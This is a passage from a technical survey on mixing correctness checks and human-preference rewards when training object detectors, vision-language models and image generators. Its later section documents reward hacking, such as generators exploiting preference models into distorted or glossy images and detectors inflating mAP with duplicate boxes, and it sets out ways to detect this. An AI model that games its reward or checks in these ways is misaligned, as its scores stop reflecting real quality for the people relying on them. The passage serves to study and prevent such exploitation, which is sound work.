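Other experiments replaced the volunteers with a program. On a button-pressing task where 10% of the answers were wrong, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with a hand-written formula and a correction, and 16.0% of the time without the formula. With 15% wrong, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%. The method still worked when Cao and colleagues reversed the formula's sign, because the correction takes the formula's score as an input and learned to undo the reversal.

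That flexibility could be a drawback in vision. If people can't see the difference between two boxes with IoUs of 0.80 and 0.84, their votes will split evenly, and given enough such votes, the correction will learn to cancel the difference in IoU. In a weighted sum, the formula still affects the reward however people vote. A correction therefore suits a formula that is a rough guess, while a weighted sum or a veto suits one that measures something people tend to miss. Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1, which also limits how much of the formula it can cancel.

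*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used the plainer design. A simulated off-road robot trained on a standardized task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times a standardized human reward learned from 350 comparisons. With the task reward alone, it reached its goal without a collision 67.5% of the time. Adding a human reward trained only on people's choices, at a weight of 0.2, gave 65.0%. A human reward with a penalty on large values and sudden jumps gave 81.7%. In blind comparisons, three annotators chose the robot's routes 23% of the time when it had trained with the unpenalized human reward and 82% of the time when it had trained with the penalized one.

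The researchers also had people tick reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or a shorter path, and trained the human reward to predict those reasons. This helped when there was no penalty, but added little or nothing to the penalty at a weight of 0.2. The tests covered only a few scenes and about 30 runs per version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a poorly trained human reward added nothing at either weight, so tuning the weight alone would not have made it useful.

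*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) also uses preferences to choose the reward formula. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and the method keeps the one that agrees most often with a set of comparisons. It then adds a learned correction and limits both parts to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither can dominate. One reason to use preferences for this choice is that a formula can reward success too narrowly. For example, a robot rewarded mostly for driving in a nail may learn to hit it with the hammer's handle. The comparisons came from Gemini rather than people, but a few hundred human choices could select among detection formulas in the same way, for example to set the penalty for a false box.

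### A sketch for a detector

The following design for an object detector is a construction from these parts, not a result. No experiment described here has tested it.

1. The detector samples eight lists of boxes for each image. A program gives each list a task reward $T$ between 0 and 1, such as the F1 score with IoU as partial credit.
2. Annotators compare pairs of lists with nearly equal $T$, looking at one enlarged region at a time. They know what the boxes are for, such as display on a screen or cropping.
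3. The developer sets a scale $k$ for the task reward and trains a correction $h$, limited to between −2 and 2, so that $kT + h$ predicts the choices.
4. A veto removes any positive correction from a list whose $T$ is more than 0.05 below the best list for that image.

Because $h$ has no natural zero, the program first subtracts its average over the lists for the image. With $\bar h$ for the result and $v$ equal to 1 where the veto applies, the reward is

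$$R = kT + \bar h - v \max(\bar h, 0)$$

The next table shows this calculation for four lists with $k = 10$. At that value, people have a 73% chance of preferring a list whose $T$ is 0.1 higher than the other's.

| List of boxes | $T$ | $\bar h$ | Without veto | With veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, but the outline hides a cat's ears | 0.82 | −0.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Slightly looser, ears visible | 0.80 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
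| Neat, but one animal has no box | 0.60 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| All animals found, boxes visibly off-center | 0.78 | −1.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The task reward gives the looser and tighter boxes similar scores, and the correction moves the looser ones ahead. The veto puts the list with a missing animal last, even though annotators who looked only at its neat boxes might like it. Group-relative training would then compare the four totals as usual.

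Several choices in this sketch are guesses. A developer could fit $k$ to people's votes, but people overlook small errors, so the fitted value might be too low to teach the detector precise edges. Setting $k$ by hand brings back the problem of choosing a weight. The margin of 0.05 is also arbitrary. If it is too wide, the veto rarely applies, and if it is too narrow, human judgment only breaks near-ties.

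It is also unclear how to turn judgments of small regions into a score for a whole list of boxes. Adding up the region scores would favor crowded images and long lists, while averaging them could hide one serious mistake among many good boxes. No one has established how soon the annotators would need to compare outputs from the improved detector.

The largest uncertainty is whether $h$ would learn anything useful. If annotators choose almost at random between two lists with equal $T$, the correction will be noise, and the developer should train on $T$ alone. The developer can test this before any training run by collecting a few hundred comparisons, with several people judging each pair.

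## Adding human preference to correctness checks in models that describe images

A vision-language model outputs text, so developers can train it using chatbot methods with little change. The model samples its answer token by token, each answer has a known probability, and a person can compare two answers by reading them next to the image. Developers already combine correctness checks and preference rewards in the same training run.

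### What a correctness check can and can't tell

For a question with a known answer, the usual reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopChain*, use this reward to train Alibaba's Qwen models. In group-relative training, its effect depends only on the share $p$ of the sampled answers that are correct:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

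If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are correct, the wrong answer gets −2.65 and each correct one gets 0.38. An answer with the rarer result therefore has a larger effect on training.

The correctness check doesn't show why an answer is wrong. If the question is how many dots several ladybirds have in total, a model gets 0 whether it miscounts the dots on one ladybird or counts correctly and adds wrongly. Misreading the image is a common cause of failure. In *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify the errors that a 7-billion-parameter model still made on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, after group-relative training. The classifying model attributed 48.9% of the errors to misread images.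 Wang and colleagues had people classify the errors of a much larger model, and perception errors were again the largest group.

One remedy is to train the model on questions that require it to keep looking at the image. Wang and colleagues generated questions in which each step identifies the object needed for the next, with a number as the final answer. Several annotators solved each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which all the annotators agreed. Adding these questions to the training set improved the scores of each of two models on 20 of 24 benchmarks. Training on single-step versions gave an average score of 64.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for the full chains.

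Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, instead reward the model's description of the image separately from its final answer. They measure how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty about each word of the description:

$$H(\text{word} \mid \text{question, earlier words}) - H(\text{word} \mid \text{image, question, earlier words})$$

Here $H$ is entropy. A low score suggests the model is guessing from the question. The method samples several descriptions, continues only the highest-scoring ones to a full answer, and uses the score as an extra reward. With eight full answers per question, average accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 66.3% for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the selection of descriptions, and say the extra reward mostly stabilizes training. The score measures dependence on the image, not accuracy, so a model that confidently counts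 three dots as four can still score well.

A simple match also gives 0 to a correct answer in the wrong format. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses a three-level reward to separate wrong answers from wrong formatting, and trains the model to answer consistently when a question is reworded. Under stress tests such as rewording, average accuracy fell by at most 1%, compared with about 3% for GRPO.

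These correctness checks can't score answers to a request such as "Describe this photo for someone who can't see it." Many answers would be acceptable, and people want one that is useful, clear and free of invented objects. Human preference is meant to supply that judgment.

### Captions trained on stored ratings

Google researchers trained a captioning model on human judgments more than three years before their colleagues proposed human feedback for vision models in 2023. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) used about 130,000 captions that people had rated while evaluating earlier models. Each caption had yes-or-no answers from ten people on whether it was good, for a total of 1.3 million answers. Reusing these ratings cost nothing extra. Collecting them from scratch would take about 1,800 hours, even at five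 seconds per answer.

The difficulty was that REINFORCE needs a reward for whatever caption the model samples, and almost none of those captions had ratings. Sharma and colleagues tried two solutions. The first was a rating estimator, an early reward model, which scored new captions. The second trained only on the stored captions, with the update

$$\frac{p_\theta(c \mid I)}{q(c \mid I)}\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid I)$$

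Here $r$ is the human rating of caption $c$ for image $I$, and the baseline $b$ is the average rating. The fraction compares the caption's probability under the current model, $p_\theta$, with its probability of being drawn from the stored set, $q$. Both versions kept the ordinary imitation loss to restrain the model.

On 1,000 new images, a different group of raters called 66.2% of the original model's captions good, compared with 68.4% after training on the stored ratings. Adding the well-rated captions to the imitation data made no clear difference, so the gain probably came from learning which captions to avoid.

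The estimator didn't help either. With a heavy weight on its scores, the model produced the same malformed caption for every image, such as an empty string or a single period, yet the estimator scored these captions above 0.9. Its training data consisted of captions from working models and included no empty ones. Training on stored ratings avoids this failure, but the ratings cover only the mistakes of older models.

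### Giving the reward model facts about the image

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, applied the full chatbot training process to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Crowd workers compared 10,000 pairs of answers for $3,000. They chose the answer with less invented content (hallucination) and considered helpfulness only if the two answers tied.

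In early experiments, the reward model often missed made-up details because it and the model being trained started from the same model and were both weak at interpreting images. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra text for each image, either five human-written captions or three written explanations of the correct answer. If none of the captions mentions a dog, the reward model can use that as evidence against an answer that does. The model being trained never receives this text, so it doesn't need captions when it is used.

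The 2023 system also added two rewards that a program computes. On questions with a known answer, a correct choice earned 2 points. A length penalty discouraged rambling. It equaled the answer's length as a fraction of the 896-token maximum, multiplied by 10, or by 40 for detailed descriptions, so a 300-token detailed description lost 13.4 points. The system is an early example of using a preference score and a correctness check on the same answer.

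The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions that tend to lead models to invent details, graded from 0 to 6. GPT-4 graded the answers on both. MMBench is a multiple-choice test.

| Training, per Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
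| With ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| With RLHF and extra facts | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing without improving the MMHal-Bench grade. Sun and colleagues report that the model exploited the reward model by writing longer answers. The extra facts raised the grade and recovered most of the loss on MMBench, but the share of answers with invented details didn't fall, going from 67% to 68% for this model and from 55% to 57% for a larger one. The grade probably rose because it also rewards informative answers, so the method made answers more useful but no more truthful, at least on this small test.

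### Correcting the faulty words

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLHF-V* that annotators shouldn't be asked to compare long descriptions. One description may get the time on a clock wrong and the other the number of people, and choosing one doesn't establish the correct time. They instead asked annotators to rewrite only the faulty parts of an answer. The corrected answer becomes the preferred one and the original the rejected one, so the two differ only where the model was wrong.

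The team collected corrections for 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages, so annotators fixed about 3,700 passages in all. At an assumed three minutes per answer, this would take 70 hours. Training used a version of DPO that gives corrected tokens more weight:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p\Big]$$

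Here $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is 5. If 10 of an answer's 80 tokens are corrections, they carry 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

People then marked what each model had made up in its answers to 146 prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error. All the trained versions also learned from VQAv2, a set of questions about images, with short answers written by people.

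| Training, per Yu and colleagues | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| VQAv2 and corrections, plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| VQAv2 and corrections, weighted DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The corrections account for the whole reduction in invented objects and wrong positions. Much of the improvement on numbers came from VQAv2, which also produced half of the overall reduction. The extra weight on corrected tokens made a difference of only two percentage points, or three answers.

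Corrections also required fewer labels than comparisons, with about 200 corrections reducing invented details as much as 2,200 comparisons from the data of Sun and colleagues. Training the model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model, instead raised its overall error rate to 75.3%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model learns to make things up when it is trained on descriptions that go far beyond what it can see. Corrections stay close to what the model itself wrote, which may be why they are safer to learn from.

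The gains came with some loss of detail. On LLaVA-Bench, scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning, although the conversation score rose.

### Training on both signals at once

According to *ASTERISM* (2026), recent vision-language models often combine answer-checking rewards with rewards from preference models. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) clearly describes how this works in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

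A router examines each prompt's task type and sends the answer to the matching reward:

- For math and science questions, a program compares the answer with the reference.
- For counting, the reward depends on how accurate the number is.
- For points, the reward depends on whether the point falls inside the true box.
- For boxes, the reward is generalized IoU, which also subtracts the share of the smallest enclosing rectangle that neither box covers.
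- For open-ended requests, one of two reward models supplies a preference score, depending on whether the prompt includes an image.

Generalized IoU helps when the boxes don't touch. If two 10 by 10 boxes lie side by side, 10 pixels apart, ordinary IoU is 0 and generalized IoU is −0.33. If they are 30 pixels apart, ordinary IoU is still 0 but generalized IoU drops to −0.6, so the model can learn that the first miss was closer.

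The developers rescaled every reward to between 0 and 1. Group-relative training compares answers only within a prompt, so it never directly compares a box score with a preference score. The developers also removed questions that the model could solve without the image and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

The report calls the preference part RLHF, but another vision-language model ranked the pairs used to train the reward models. Human judgment could affect the rankings only through whatever that model had learned from people.

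| Test, per the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (VibeEval, graded by GPT-4o) | 47.2 | 54.7 |
| Math with images (MathVision) | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO) | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| Finding a moment in a video (Charades-STA) | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Reading text (OCRBench) | 87.6 | 86.6 |
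| Learning from instructional videos (Video-MMMU) | 53.1 | 43.3 |

Most scores rose, but Video-MMMU fell by almost 10 points. When GPT-4o judged responses to real user prompts, the model gained about 22 rating points, which corresponds to a 53% win rate against its earlier version. These figures compare the model before and after the whole mixed stage, so they don't show how much the preference reward added.

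The developers also had trouble getting one model to perform as well on each task as reinforcement learning on that task alone. They suspect that the tasks conflict over response length, because math problems reward long reasoning while finding and counting objects pushes the model toward short answers. Reward hacking and differences in difficulty between tasks may also contribute.

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar division. Tasks with a checkable answer get a correctness reward, and the rest get preference modeling with added constraints. Training ran for 1,400 iterations. It too found that perception tasks shorten the model's answers. To compensate, the model generates several answers in parallel when it is used and cross-checks them. The 10-billion-parameter model rivals or beats some models 10 to 20 times its size, but its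 pre-training and parallel answering contributed to that result along with its rewards. The image encoder stayed frozen during reinforcement learning, so the rewards could change how the model uses visual information but couldn't make the encoder pick up details it had missed.

A weakness of routing is that each answer gets only one of the two rewards. A correct math answer earns nothing for being clear, and a false but appealing description isn't penalized unless the preference model detects the error. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an example from training on text in Indian languages. Training against an AI judge of helpfulness reduced the share of answers in the right script from 98.6% to 24.5% on tasks that called for English. Using a mixture of 70% judged prompts and 30% prompts with a correctness check didn't solve the problem, probably because the checks didn't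 apply to the answers that the judge scored. The developers left this version out of their released model.

When an image question has a known answer, a developer can apply both a correctness check and human preference, as Sun and colleagues did. Pronesti and colleagues' correctness-first ranking would also suit these questions.

### Judges that rely on the text

A preference model receives the image but may be able to predict most human votes from the text alone. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with no microwave. A fluent description that includes a microwave can look more complete than a shorter, accurate one, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the wording alone. If the preference model relies on the wording, training will teach the vision model to mention likely objects even when they are absent.

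Vision-language models were poor judges of answers about images in 2025. VL-RewardBench asks a model to choose the better of two such answers, so guessing scores about 50%. In the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.3%, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters 51.9%, GPT-4o 62.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.4%. MiMo-VL scored 61.9% before its mixed training and 62.7% after, so training with a reward model hardly improved its own judgment. A model trained on preference pairs should do better than these general models.

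Newer judges are built to examine the image before judging answers. The one in *MJ1* (2026) writes down what it sees before comparing the answers, because attention to the image fades as the text grows. Describing the image first improved accuracy even without training. Reinforcement learning then added a reward for reaching the same verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. With only 3 billion active parameters, the judge outperformed far larger models and set a new best result on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

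Correctness checks don't guarantee that a model uses the image either. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) compared two training runs on the same images and questions. In one run, the prompt also included a caption that gave the model enough information to answer, and the model earned nearly full reward. When tested on images alone, this model had improved by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the model trained without captions. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by showing captions only to the reward model.

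How much a model can learn without the images depends on the questions. In the same study, training with a blank gray canvas in place of every image produced almost no gain, but on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, training without the images produced much of the gain that real images did. A developer can therefore train once on gray canvases to check whether training on a question set improves visual skill.

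Another option is to add a separate reward for faithfulness to the image. In one design from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large vision-language model is given the image, question and answer, and judges whether the image supports the answer. Full support scores 2 points, partial support 0.5 and no support −2, and this score has half weight in the total reward. A refusal scores 0, so the model is rewarded more for refusing than for giving an unsupported answer, and most for giving a fully supported one.

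Such rewards can fail too. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested six reward designs on models that take both images and sound and tend to answer from the wrong one. None of the six stopped this, including two in which a judge had to answer the question from the model's description alone. Once a model had written its reasoning, its preference between the possible answers depended far more on that text than on the image or sound. A judge that reads a long, confident answer may also rely too much on the text, although the study tested only the models in training, not judges.

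### What carries over to boxes and masks

The router can be reused directly because MiMo-VL already trains on boxes and open-ended answers in one run. MiMo-VL's box accuracy rose, but the preference models never scored boxes. The run therefore shows that one model can be trained with both rewards, but it doesn't test whether the preference reward improves localization.

Correcting outputs by hand should also work well for lists of bounding boxes. If an annotator moves one edge of one box, the old and new lists form a preference pair that differs in a single coordinate. In a list of ten boxes with six tokens each, that coordinate is 1.7% of the tokens, and the weighting used by Yu and colleagues would raise its share of the total weight to 7.8%. A fully corrected list can also serve as the reference for computing IoU, while a corrected description is less reusable because a new description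 can be right in different words.

A detector that outputs its boxes as tokens assigns a probability to every list of boxes, so it could also learn from stored ratings using the method of Sharma and colleagues. A company that already has people approve or reject its detector's output can use those decisions as ratings at no extra cost.

Captions are much less useful as extra facts when a judge scores boxes or outlines. The caption "People crossing a street" may help the judge reject an invented dog, but it doesn't specify where any person's outline ends. To score a box, the judge needs the reference box, and once that exists, a program can measure the overlap between the two without a judge.

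The text shortcut takes a different form when the output is a list of coordinates. There is no fluent prose to reward, and the judge can't tell from the numbers whether a box fits, so the developer would have to draw the boxes on the image first. How accurately the judge reads the image then matters more than it does for descriptions. Given the low benchmark scores of 2025, the developer has reason to test the judge on boxes with known errors before using it as a reward.

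## How combined rewards are exploited, and how to check for it

A reward estimates how good an output is, and that estimate is always too high for some outputs. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or just overrated. Early in training, outputs that score higher are mostly better. Once the model has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining gain in reward comes from overrated outputs. Adding a second reward changes which outputs are overrated but never eliminates them.

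### Why training finds the flaws

A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't rule this out. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimum under this penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, apart from rescaling. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this to compare two pictures for the same prompt. If the first scores $d$ points higher than the second, the ratio of their probabilities changes as follows:

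$$\text{ratio after training} = \text{ratio at the start} \times e^{d/\beta}$$

Tuning on a mistaken reward can make a rare flaw common. Suppose the first picture shows a person with a bent arm and the second shows a person with a normal one. The starting model produces the first picture a tenth as often as the second, but the reward mistakenly scores it 0.5 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is 148, so the tuned model produces the flawed picture about 15 times as often as the normal one. With $\beta = 0.5$, it produces the flawed picture 0.27 times as often, which is still almost three times the original ratio.

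A flaw can also become more common without the reward favoring it. If images with and without the flaw get the same score, training doesn't correct it, and the model can drift toward it while improving something else.

### What each kind of reward overlooks

Preference rewards tend to push generators toward a uniform, glossy look. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that generators trained on these rewards often collapse into a few recurring styles, colors and visual templates. When Yang and colleagues compared the reward models HPSv3 and DiT-Reward in training runs, faces and objects eventually became frontal and rigid, and the images accumulated details that nobody had requested.

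A picture can get the full reward for matching its prompt as soon as the requested objects are recognizable. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval's object checks alone, the objects were correct but the backgrounds became simple or disappeared. Pictures can also become cluttered if the reward gives credit for requested content but has no penalty for additions. For example, Ban and colleagues' generator added a wooden horse beside a cup of tea.

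A text-reading reward measures even less of the picture. When He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one, the model's text score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but its pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds, and their average HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The GenEval score also fell, from 0.63 to 0.52, so exploiting one automatic reward made the model worse on another.

Models trained with box rewards typically produce duplicates and guesses. *VLM-R1* (2025) reports that using plain mAP as a reward led a vision-language model trained to detect objects to list far too many object categories and to repeat boxes. This happens because average precision goes down the list of boxes in order of confidence and measures precision only at the points where the detector finds another object. If the first two boxes find both objects in the picture, the score is already perfect, and eight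 wrong boxes after them do not lower it. Adding a penalty for redundant predictions fixed the problem.

How readily a detector guesses depends on how its reward weighs misses against false boxes. Suppose it is unsure whether a dark shape is a person. The recall reward of Pinto and colleagues has no penalty for a box on an empty patch, so drawing one always raises the expected reward. In the error count that Chaybouti and colleagues used, a miss counts as 1 and a false box as 0.3, so a box is worth drawing if its chance of being right exceeds 0.3/1.3, or 23%. Under an F1 reward, that chance must exceed half the current F1, or 36% for a detector with an F1 of 0.72. All three rewards encourage boxes that are more likely wrong than right. That may suit a search tool, but it could be a serious fault in a system that triggers an alarm for every box.

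A well-designed box reward can also remove faults that imitation training leaves. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, deleting duplicate boxes after imitation training improved the score on VisDrone, a set of crowded aerial images, by 15.3%. After reinforcement learning, the same step improved it by only 0.1%, because few duplicates were left.

### The experiments at UCLA

The most systematic comparison comes from the University of California, Los Angeles. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images as tokens, with four different rewards:

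- HPS, a model of human preference
- Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each run was set to last about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight scores, most of which were not used for training in any given run. Training with the detector or ORM raised the scores for matching the prompt but lowered those for preference and image quality. HPS had the opposite effect, and the scores in that run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The combined reward raised both groups of scores moderately and more steadily, though the colors remained oversaturated.

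All four runs produced distorted structures, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one undistorted and one distorted picture for the same prompt. They counted how often each scorer scored the undistorted picture higher.

| Scorer, per Hong and colleagues | Sound picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher |
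|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the detector gave both pictures the same score in most pairs. The detector could correct HPS on at most 46 of the 202 pairs, so adding the two gives a reward that doesn't reliably penalize distortion. The aesthetic score tended to favor the distorted picture, so adding it could have made the reward worse.

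The researchers' remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". The researchers didn't train the model, but started with a short question and used an automatic procedure to improve its wording on about 200 labeled pictures. In each round, a language model examined misjudged pictures, suggested what the question had missed and rewrote it, and the procedure kept the most accurate versions. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

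The next table shows GPT-4o's grades for the larger Janus-Pro model (7 billion parameters) on the WISE benchmark. Consistency measures how well the picture fits the prompt. The last two columns show the grades after adding ArtifactReward to the training reward.

| Training reward, per Hong and colleagues | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Realism, with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, with ArtifactReward |
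|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | | |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful than before training. The detector alone also reduced realism. Combining them helped considerably on this test, raising all three grades above the starting model's, but it didn't remove the distortions. ArtifactReward improved realism in all four runs but lowered the aesthetic grade in three, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color.

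The result depends on the starting model. With the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, every reward improved all three grades, probably because the starting pictures were so poor that almost any training helped. Exploitation may therefore do more net harm to a generator whose pictures are already good.

### Two preference models, both exploited

In Yang and colleagues' matched runs, using the more accurate preference model, DiT-Reward, didn't prevent exploitation. Both runs penalized moving away from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded pictures for 2,048 prompts, and their grades weren't part of the training reward.

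In the DiT-Reward run, the average reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a six-point lead means people would prefer the new picture 99.8% of the time. But GPT-5's grades, averaged over the run, were only 0.12 points higher than its average grade for the starting model on a ten-point scale. The judges' grades peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. By about step 1,020, exploitation was visible in both runs.

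The two reward models were trained on the same mixture of votes but failed in partly different ways. HPSv3 pushed saturation and contrast too far, sometimes with implausible colors and shapes. DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better but led to muted colors, stray faces and a weaker match to the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the underlying networks, since DiT-Reward is based on an image generator and HPSv3 on a vision-language model.

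### A detector that falls behind the generator

A fixed automatic check can become less accurate as generators improve. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments of pictures that eight generators made for the original GenEval prompts. Three people judged each picture, and the majority decided whether it matched the prompt.

| Generator, per Kamath and colleagues | GenEval (%) | People (%) |
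|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap grew from 2.4 points for the oldest generator to 17.7 for Gemini. It also affects rankings, since GenEval scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini while people rated the two almost equal. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, where a dining table usually has chairs or people around it. It failed to recognize a correct table that a newer generator rendered differently. GenEval's position rule can also reject a suitcase under a table because their bounding boxes overlap too much.

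This matters even more when GenEval is the reward. He et al. raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 0.95, well above Gemini's, even though people nearly always accept Gemini's pictures. The tuned model has probably learned both to follow prompts and to draw objects the way the detector expects.

Kamath and colleagues propose a replacement that uses a vision-language model to check each element of the prompt separately. It scores a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a method that uses one question about the whole prompt. They argue that simple questions should stay reliable for longer, but they also recommend repeated checks against human judgments.

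### When a second reward protects the first

A second reward helps when it gives a low score to outputs that the first overrates, but fails when it overrates them too. In the following invented example, the prompt asks for a bear playing tennis.

| Picture | Preference | Detector | Sum of two | Artifact check | Sum of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, racket partly hidden | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
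| Vivid colors, no racket | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Bear and racket on a bare background | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Vivid and complete, but with three arms | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The preference score alone ranks the picture without a racket first. The detector alone gives the bare picture and the three-armed bear the same score. The sum of the two scores correctly ranks the natural picture above the bare one and the one without a racket, but it puts the three-armed bear first because neither score penalizes the extra arm. Adding the artifact check moves the natural picture to the top.

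If two reward scores have errors with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, averaging the scores multiplies the error variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% when their correlation is 0.8. Even with uncorrelated errors, training can exploit the error that remains.

Experiments by Liang and colleagues fit this pattern. When they added HPS to GenEval, the backgrounds returned and exploitation began later, but with enough training the shortcuts could still become dominant. Adding rewards also sacrifices some progress on the first one. Their Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.976 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone and 0.924 when trained with HPS and CLIP as well.

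Two preference models trained on the same votes make a poor pair because they can share errors. Combining HPSv3 and DiT-Reward might cancel some of their opposite errors in color, but training with either one produced frontal, rigid faces. Before training, a developer can use Hong and colleagues' test and score a few hundred pairs of sound and flawed outputs with both rewards. The pairs where neither reward scores the sound output higher show which flaws the combination will miss.

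### A checking procedure

The first three checks are cheap enough to repeat throughout a run. The next three are for checkpoints that the developer might release.

1. Hold out a reward. At least one score should play no part in training, and it should come from a different network and different votes than the training reward. A measure of variety is also useful, such as the average distance between pictures for the same prompt. Scores that help select training examples don't count as held out. For example, He and colleagues list the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but their method uses both to decide which pictures to penalize.

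2. Plot the held-out reward against the trained one. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP's match between picture and prompt while tracking HPS. After 200 steps, CLIP was up 3.4% and HPS was almost unchanged. After 300 steps, CLIP was up 6.6% and HPS down 2.6%. Averages can hide damage to some of the pictures, so Ba and colleagues also count the share of pictures that score worse than the original model's on every reward. Small dips may be noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that scoring one picture per prompt gives a standard error of 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another, and that four pictures per prompt roughly halve it.

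3. Look at samples at fixed steps. Using the same prompts and starting noise each time makes changes easier to see. The prompts should leave style and background open, because that is where an unrequested habit shows. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* automates part of this work by having a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles in every test picture.

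4. Run blind human comparisons against the starting model. Each pair should use the same prompt, with the sides assigned at random. The starting model is a better opponent than the previous checkpoint, because a series of small losses is hard to detect one step at a time.

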